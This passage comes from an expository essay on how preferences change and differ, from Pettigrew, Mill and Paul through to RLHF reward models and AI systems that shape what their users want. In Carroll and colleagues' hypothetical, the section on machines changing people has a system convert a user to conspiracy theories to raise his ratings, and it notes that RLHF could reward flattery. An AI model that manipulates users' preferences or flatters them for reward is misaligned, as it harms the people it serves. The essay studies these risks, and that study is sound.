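which is true when w is below 5/7, or about 0.71. With w = 0.6 the police job scores 5.8, and with w = 0.8 it scores 4.4. Conservation scores 5 whatever the weights. If all three selves count equally, the police job scores (3 + 3 + 10) / 3, or about 5.3, and wins narrowly.

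So Aneri's choice depends on how much weight she gives each of her selves, and Pettigrew thinks rationality puts few limits on those weights. He suggests giving more weight to selves who are closely connected to the present one, for instance by sharing its memories, beliefs and values.

Pettigrew also thinks that a past self's preferences can deserve some weight because of the sacrifices that self made. In his example, Blandine spent years training to be a musician when she would have liked to see more of her friends. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics. Her earlier work helped her win a university place, so Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to her old goal of becoming a musician. He compares her to a young woman who takes account of her dead grandmother's wish that she go to university, because the grandmother gave up a great deal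 for her education.

But Blandine, unlike the grandmother, changed her mind. Pettigrew answers that each of Blandine's earlier selves also kept its values for as long as it existed. This will persuade only people who already think of her as a series of selves, so anyone who thinks of her as one woman who changed her mind can still agree with Brandt.

The freedom to choose weights is also a weakness, because if Aneri already wants to join the police, she can choose weights that support it. If she gives most weight to selves who share her present values, she will often reach nearly the same answer as if she had considered only her present preferences.

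### Counting pleasure whenever it occurs

Hedonists, who think that pleasure and pain are all that make a life go well or badly, don't need to decide which of Aneri's changing preferences should count. They add up how much she would enjoy each career while it lasted, much as Kahneman and colleagues add up the moments of an episode. What she thinks of police work beforehand matters only if the thought itself is pleasant or unpleasant.

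A common objection to hedonism is that it would favour remaking people to enjoy whatever is cheap. Suppose a $15 curry gives Ben 8 units of pleasure, and a harmless pill would let him get those 8 units from a $1 bowl of rice instead. The pill would save him $14 a meal, which could buy more pleasure for him or someone else. That may sound sensible for food, but the philosopher Richard Arneson (2006) imagines a pill that would replace a person's devotion to a spouse, friends and philosophy with desires that are easier to satisfy. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses this thought experiment.

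Arneson was writing about the satisfaction of desires, but the objection applies equally to pleasure. It also troubles Bricker, who thinks a prudent person will, where possible, come to want what they get. In one of his examples, a philosopher can take a job in rural Wyoming or drive a taxi in New York. The philosopher now hates the idea of country life, but would come to love it and be far more satisfied than they would be driving a taxi, so by Bricker's method they should take the job in Wyoming.

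Many people would accept the move to Wyoming but refuse Arneson's pill. Learning to enjoy rodeos adds a pleasure, and the philosopher can see what he is coming to like. The pill would destroy his love for particular people, who may also need him. A hedonist can point out that real pills would be risky and that abandoned families suffer, but would have to recommend the pill if it were safe and left nobody else worse off.

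### Judges who know both pleasures

John Stuart Mill, himself a hedonist, thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as in amount. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both clearly prefer, regardless of any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If they disagree, the majority decides.

A majority can't tell Anna what she enjoys most. The minority who liked very sweet water best had no reason to doubt their own liking just because most people disagreed. Mill could reply that his test is for broad kinds of pleasure, such as poetry and eating. But people with musical anhedonia have heard plenty of music and get no pleasure from it. If we exclude them as judges because they don't enjoy music, only people who enjoy it can judge it, and if we include them, the result depends partly on how many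 such people there are.

Changing tastes cause a further problem, because many judges experienced the two pleasures at different times in their lives. Nagel's adventurer has experienced both ways of life by the time she is old, but she judges them by an old woman's tastes and a distant memory of the adventures. Mill knew that some people who love poetry when young later settle for idleness. He said they had lost their capacity for the higher pleasure, a capacity he compared to a tender plant. But someone who gives up drinking for poetry may equally have lost the capacity to enjoy drinking. A fair judge would have to enjoy both pleasures at the time of judging, and for some pairs there may be few such people.

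### Choosing what one can't imagine

Every method that uses future preferences or pleasures assumes that people can predict them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that they can't for some of life's largest decisions, such as having a first child.

1. To choose rationally by what each outcome would be like for her, Carla must be able to put a value on living through each one.
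2. To do this in a way that makes the choice authentically her own, she must be able to imagine each outcome from the inside.
3. Nobody can imagine what some experiences are like without having had them.
4. Having a first child is such an experience, and it may also change what she cares about most.
5. So she can't rationally choose whether to have a child by what it would be like for her.

Paul's solution is for Carla to ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become. Critics have pointed out that this seems to give up the second premise, because Carla can answer that question without imagining being a parent.

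Many other replies deny that Carla has to imagine an experience to know how good it is likely to be. She can ask parents. Suppose that 40 percent of people like her value parenthood at 2 and 60 percent at 4, on a scale where she values remaining childless at 3. The expected value of parenthood is then

0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2,

so she should have a child. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (2009) found that other people's reports can beat imagination. Women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date more accurately from one other woman's report than from the man's photograph and profile.

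The more people differ, the less one person can learn from such reports. If every parent valued parenthood at 3.2, Carla could be fairly confident that she would too. With the 40–60 split, she has a 40 percent chance of valuing parenthood less than remaining childless, unless she can find out which group she resembles. Even a large group's average opinion of abstract art was a poor guide to one woman's taste. Reports about parenthood could be better or worse guides.

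Parents' reports also raise Deborah's problem. Geißler and Laude reported in 2016 that about a fifth of parents regret having had children. The rest may be glad partly because parenthood changed their values, so their answers don't show that Carla should judge by those values now.

Reuter and Messerli (2018) suggest weighing the unknown experience against other considerations, which can sometimes settle the choice whatever the experience is like. Suppose Carla gives a weight of 0.40 to her partner's wish for a child, 0.35 to money, which counts equally for both sides, and 0.25 to what parenthood is like. The case for a child scores at least 0.40 + 0.175 = 0.575, and the case against scores at most 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425. This method helps only people who give the experience less than half the weight, and Paul could reply that an experience might turn out good or bad enough to outweigh everything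 else.

### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain what is wrong with some adaptive preferences, which shift toward what a person already has or can get. Elster rejected the idea that only satisfied preferences matter, because it absurdly implies that the fox loses nothing by being denied grapes he no longer wants. The fox stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, through a process he neither chose nor noticed.

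Elster had no objection to some preferences that fit a person's circumstances, such as those of someone who tries a thing and finds it disappointing, or who deliberately trains themselves to want less, as the Stoics advised. Von Weizsäcker's theorem about adaptive preferences concerns only the direction in which tastes move, so it doesn't distinguish these people from the fox.

The economist Amartya Sen gave a more serious example. In 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine began, researchers near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about one widow in forty did, although widows were often especially deprived. These answers are about health, not preferences, but they suggest that people who expect little may not complain, so a government that relied on such answers would give them the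 least help.

It is harder to say when anyone else may discount a preference. A history of limited options can't be enough, because most ordinary tastes have one. Nobody discounts the musical tastes of the Tsimane', who grew up with little Western harmony, or the liking for chilli that children in Rozin's Mexican village learned from the food their families served.

One could instead discount only preferences for things that are bad for people, such as poor health or subservience. But this approach depends mostly on a judgement about what is bad, which may be wrong. Elizabeth Barnes argued in 2009 that people often dismiss disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as mere adaptation. Doing so assumes that disability makes life worse, which their testimony calls into question.

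Which preferences count may also depend on when we judge them. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from one point in time and unobjectionable from another. Suppose a woman who was never allowed to study has built a life around her family and prefers it to a career. Being steered towards that preference as a girl may have been bad for her, but her current life may now be better for her than the career she missed. Her preference is then a good reason not to push her into a career, though it doesn't justify keeping her daughter out of school.

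A trial can help when the pleasure is simple. If someone gives the fox a ladder and he enjoys the grapes, he had changed his mind about them but still liked them. If he tries them several times and still dislikes them, they may really be sour, or his taste may have changed. Nobody can run the same trial on a whole life, because trying a career might change what the woman wants.

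## What happens when a machine learns a utility function from people who differ and change?

Developers train chatbots on people's preferences even though philosophers disagree about which of a person's preferences should count. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they usually show people two replies to the same request, ask which is better, and fit one function, called a reward model, to everyone's answers. The reward model predicts which replies people will rate higher, and the developers then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well. Because the reward model is fitted to choices, its scores are decision utilities and need not measure pleasure.

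### From comparisons to scores

The standard formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If replies A and B have scores u(A) and u(B), the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(u(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = u(A) − u(B). This is the logit formula that described Anna's choices between curry and stew.

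Training looks for the scores that make people's recorded answers most probable. With only two replies, if a share p of the answers favour A, the best d makes the predicted probability equal to p:

1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = p, so d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If every answer favours A, a larger d always fits better, so a small penalty on large scores is needed to keep them finite.

The formula does not distinguish hesitation from disagreement. A split of 73 to 27 gives the same d whether everyone wavers and picks A 73 percent of the time, or 73 percent of people always pick A and the rest always pick B.

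### A few large gains and many small ones

Suppose 30 percent of users get 50 units more pleasure from reply A than from B, and the other 70 percent get 5 units more from B. On average, A is better by

0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 5 = 11.5 units,

assuming that a unit means the same for everyone. But B wins 70 percent of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. A chatbot trained to get the highest score would give everyone B.

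Collecting more comparisons would not help. If the minority got only 5 units more from A, B would be better on average by 2 units, but people would still give the same answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no method can always rank options correctly by average utility from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the money.

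Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when there are more than two options, a reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all its rivals. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the options, and a model flexible enough to give any scores.

The main step is short. Write p(a, b) for the share of answers that prefer a to b. If we leave out the penalty on large scores, the best scores satisfy

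sum over b of 1 / (1 + exp(u(b) − u(a))) = sum over b of p(a, b)

for every option a. (Each option counts as winning half its comparisons with itself.) The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. Since the left side rises with u(a), an option that wins more must have a higher score.

The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose five diners get these amounts of pleasure from three dishes.

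| | Curry | Stew | Rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three diners | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Each of two diners | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average pleasure | 6 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Share of comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Three of the five prefer curry to either of the other dishes, and curry gives the most pleasure on average, but the reward model ranks stew first. Without rice on the menu, curry would win. The curry lovers could also put curry first by falsely claiming to like rice better than stew, which would lower stew's share to 40 percent. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people whose answers train a chatbot can have a similar reason to misreport what they like.

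A reward model trained on people's comparisons ranks options by average utility if individual tastes vary around each option's average in the same way, independently for each option. Asking people for ratings instead would recover the averages in more cases. But people use rating scales differently, and a few people with extreme ratings could decide the result for everyone.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that the model should estimate a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. In one version, each reply has a mean score m and a standard deviation s, and

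P(A over B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. A large s is a sign that something the model can't see, such as who is answering, affects the judgements.

They tested this on a set of comparisons in which people chose the more helpful reply in one half and the less harmful reply in the other. The data given to the model didn't show which question each person had answered. They then used jailbreak prompts, requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 25.1 percent of the prompts. Judging each reply by the bottom end of its range reduced this to 13.4 percent in the better of two versions. That version predicted which ordinary replies people found more helpful with 66.2 percent accuracy, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary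 model.

Caution makes sense when a low score may mean that a reply is dangerous. It is less clearly right when a low score reflects a difference in taste, because avoiding every reply that someone hates may leave only bland ones.

### One model for each person

Developers could instead fit a separate function to each person. This should help a lot for some pleasures, such as abstract art, where even a perfect average of other women's tastes would account for only about 19 percent of the variation in one woman's ratings.

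Liessens Dujardin and Miao (2026), in *MusicTwins*, trained a model that takes in sound and text to answer questions about music as a particular person would. They used the writings of 85 Reddit users, and gave the model a summary of each person and a searchable memory of what that person had written. They tested it on 600 questions about recordings, drawn from ten people whose writings they had not used in training, and report that its responses became more faithful to the individual. Another language model did much of the scoring by comparing the answers with what the person had written, so the test measures how well the model predicts what people write about music, which may differ from how much they enjoy it.

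*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on predicting individual choices, although it concerns moral judgements, not pleasures. In each session, participants chose 60 times which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including their years on the waiting list, their number of dependent children and how much they used to drink. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks.

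Separate neural networks, each trained on one person's answers, predicted choices better than a single language model trained on everyone's. This fits the idea that pooling hides individual differences, but pooling may not explain the whole gap. The pooled model was GPT-2, an old language model with a different design, and it was trained on a smaller share of each person's answers.

When people saw the same pair again, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. Even a model that knew everyone's usual answers would be wrong that often. People were least consistent when the choice was hard. Keswani and colleagues take this as a sign that the inconsistency is more than random noise, but the logit formula predicts the same pattern from noise alone.

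The way the fitted models differed over time is better evidence of real change. Models fitted to two of a person's sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, which steady noise would not produce, though the correlation between agreement and the time gap was only −0.12. One type of individual model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people in the least stable group than for the 147 in the most stable group. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse as more time passed after training.

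Some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' features. They may have got tired, in which case a developer should ignore the change, or worked out what mattered to them, in which case the developer should use their later answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which happened.

### Wanting something or making a mistake

The same difficulty affects every attempt to infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function R, which is what they want, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all their biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the result, p(R). Even if the observer knew what Ben would do in every possible situation, all of these descriptions would fit:

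- Ben wants roughly what he seems to want, and makes ordinary mistakes.
- He wants exactly what he does, and never makes a mistake.
- He wants the opposite of what he does, and always gets it wrong.
- He wants nothing, and would act this way whatever he wanted.

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, doesn't rule out the absurd ones here. Suppose we measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that reproduces Ben's behaviour needs only a few more lines to add that he wants to do exactly what he does, or that he wants nothing. The ordinary description also has to specify which of his actions are mistakes and how large they are, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price he would pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is therefore probably longer, although they don't prove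 this. They do show that reversing both the wants and the planner in any description gives another that fits just as well and is about as simple.

In the cold-water experiment, 69 percent of volunteers chose to repeat the longer of two painful trials. A reward model fitted to those choices would score the longer trial higher by ln(0.69 / 0.31), or about 0.8. That is correct if the volunteers wanted the trial with the better memory, but wrong if they wanted less pain and misremembered how much each trial hurt. Asking them would help only if we assumed their answers were honest and accurate, because answers, like choices, are behaviour that has to be interpreted.

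People often agree when they judge what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable want or a mistake, and that a machine would need some of these assumptions built in. The Bradley–Terry formula already assumes that errors are random and that people usually choose what they value more.

Armstrong later proposed a way to build in more of these assumptions. The Future of Life Institute podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his plan. The designer supplies the assumptions and a method of combining preferences, and the machine does most of the inference. It first identifies partial preferences, such as the comparisons a person makes when imagining a particular situation, then combines them into one utility function.

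Suppose Ben favours curry over stew by 3 units when he imagines dinner with Anna, and stew over curry by 2 when he imagines the night afterwards. Adding these puts curry ahead by 1. But if Ben also wishes he cared less about impressing Anna, the method might reduce the 3 to 1, which puts stew ahead by 1. The result depends on how much weight the designer gives to Ben's wishes about his own preferences.

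In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong worked through an artificial case of a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences, and came to suspect that there was a cleaner way to combine them than the one he had proposed. Combining different people's utility functions is harder still. *Combining individual preference utility functions* discusses weighting each person's utilities by their intensity and adding them up, but raises the objection that many preferences are about how other people live, such as which religion they follow.

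### When the machine changes the person

A chatbot or a recommender system can also change the preferences it is trying to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a variable θ for everything that affects how a person evaluates things, including tastes, beliefs and moods. Each action by the system can change the world and θ. The reward for an action, R_θ, depends on θ, so the same action can be worth different amounts before and after the person changes.

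In their main example, a system can leave a user called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first one at −100. Once he has changed, he rates each further one at +100. If the system maximises the sum of his ratings at the time, ten rounds of conspiracy theories are worth −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. Converting Bob becomes the best policy as soon as the system plans more than two steps ahead. (The sum assumes that a point means the same to Bob before and after he changes.)

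Using only Bob's initial preferences would protect him if he started out sceptical. But if he started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and would try to convert him back if he lost interest. Relying on initial preferences could also make people miserable. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

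They compare eight possible targets and find a drawback in each.

| What the system tries to satisfy | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | It may pay to make people easier to please |
| Their preferences at the end | Any influence that they end up approving of counts as a success |
| Their preferences at the start | The system may hold them to old preferences or make them unhappy later |
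| The preferences they would have had without the system | It gives up on improving those preferences, and may still change them for the worse |
| Their preferences at each moment, without altering how these develop | Often the system can only do nothing |
| Their preferences at each moment, looking just one step ahead | Clickbait can still win, and the system is less capable |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
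| Only what every set of preferences they could have rates at least as highly as inaction | Often the system can only do nothing |

The last rule would stop the system from showing Bob conspiracy theories, because his original self would rather it did nothing. But the same numbers could describe a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves the later ones, and the rule would forbid the lessons too. Telling the two cases apart requires judging which influences are acceptable, and the numbers don't include that judgement.

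Carroll and colleagues suggest that recommender systems trained on clicks resemble the first row. They liken RLHF to the second row, because people judge a reply after reading it. Training on those judgments could reward a chatbot for flattering people. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions. The examples are invented, so they show that each target can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people.

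### Setting limits on influence

In 2026, two groups tried to describe how preferences ought to develop when people use AI systems. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that a system can't avoid influencing people, so designers should limit how it does so. In their scheme, a system may improve a person's well-being only if it meets five conditions:

- It doesn't set their short-term wants against their longer-term goals and values.
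- When they look back at the end, they don't reject how things went.
- Their preferences stay close to where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
- It doesn't make the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what they want, it keeps their options open.

The condition about looking back has a weakness similar to the second row of the table, because the system may have shaped the person who does the judging. The other conditions are partly meant to prevent this, but the limit on influence has its own problems. It measures the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline in each period, then adds up those distances. Suppose an app permanently raises Ben's liking for curry from 2 to 6 out of 10. The distance is 4 in every later year, so the total after ten years is 40, although his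 taste changed only once.

The limit can also miss large changes because it compares expected values. If an app is equally likely to raise Ben's liking from 5 to 9 or lower it to 1, the expected value is still 5 and the measured influence is zero.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their five conditions are not the only reasonable ones. They also say that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, because leaving people alone may then do harm. They leave open how to measure most of the quantities and where to set the limits.

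*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) examines the risk that personal assistants will tie people to their old values. In its simulated population, each person has values, V, and their assistant has an estimate, M, of them. In every period, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V. Under the assistant's influence, V moves a fraction α of the way towards M. V also moves a fraction w of the way towards E, the values that best suit current conditions. Neighbours' influence and small random changes also affect V.

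We can see the effect by leaving out the neighbours and the randomness, and letting E move by a fixed amount v each period. Eventually V and M move at the same speed as E. M then trails V by v / λ, and V trails E by

(v / w) × (1 + α / λ).

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, a person without an assistant trails by 0.1. An assistant with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1 triples this gap to 0.3. Raising λ to 0.5, so that the assistant learns faster, cuts the gap to 0.14. Tomašev and colleagues likewise conclude that assistants that adapt to people's changing values may reduce the risk of lock-in. They also describe a trust trap, in which a person keeps relying on an assistant because the two agree so well, while both fall behind the world around them.

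The simulation assumes a pull towards the assistant's estimate, so it can't show how strong that pull is in reality. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, for at least two months. This suggests that an AI's influence can last, although the AI in that experiment changed people's views rather than holding them to old ones.

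The model also assumes that some values suit the times better than others. That may be reasonable for the norms people need in order to cooperate, but it is hard to say what E would be for a taste in curry.
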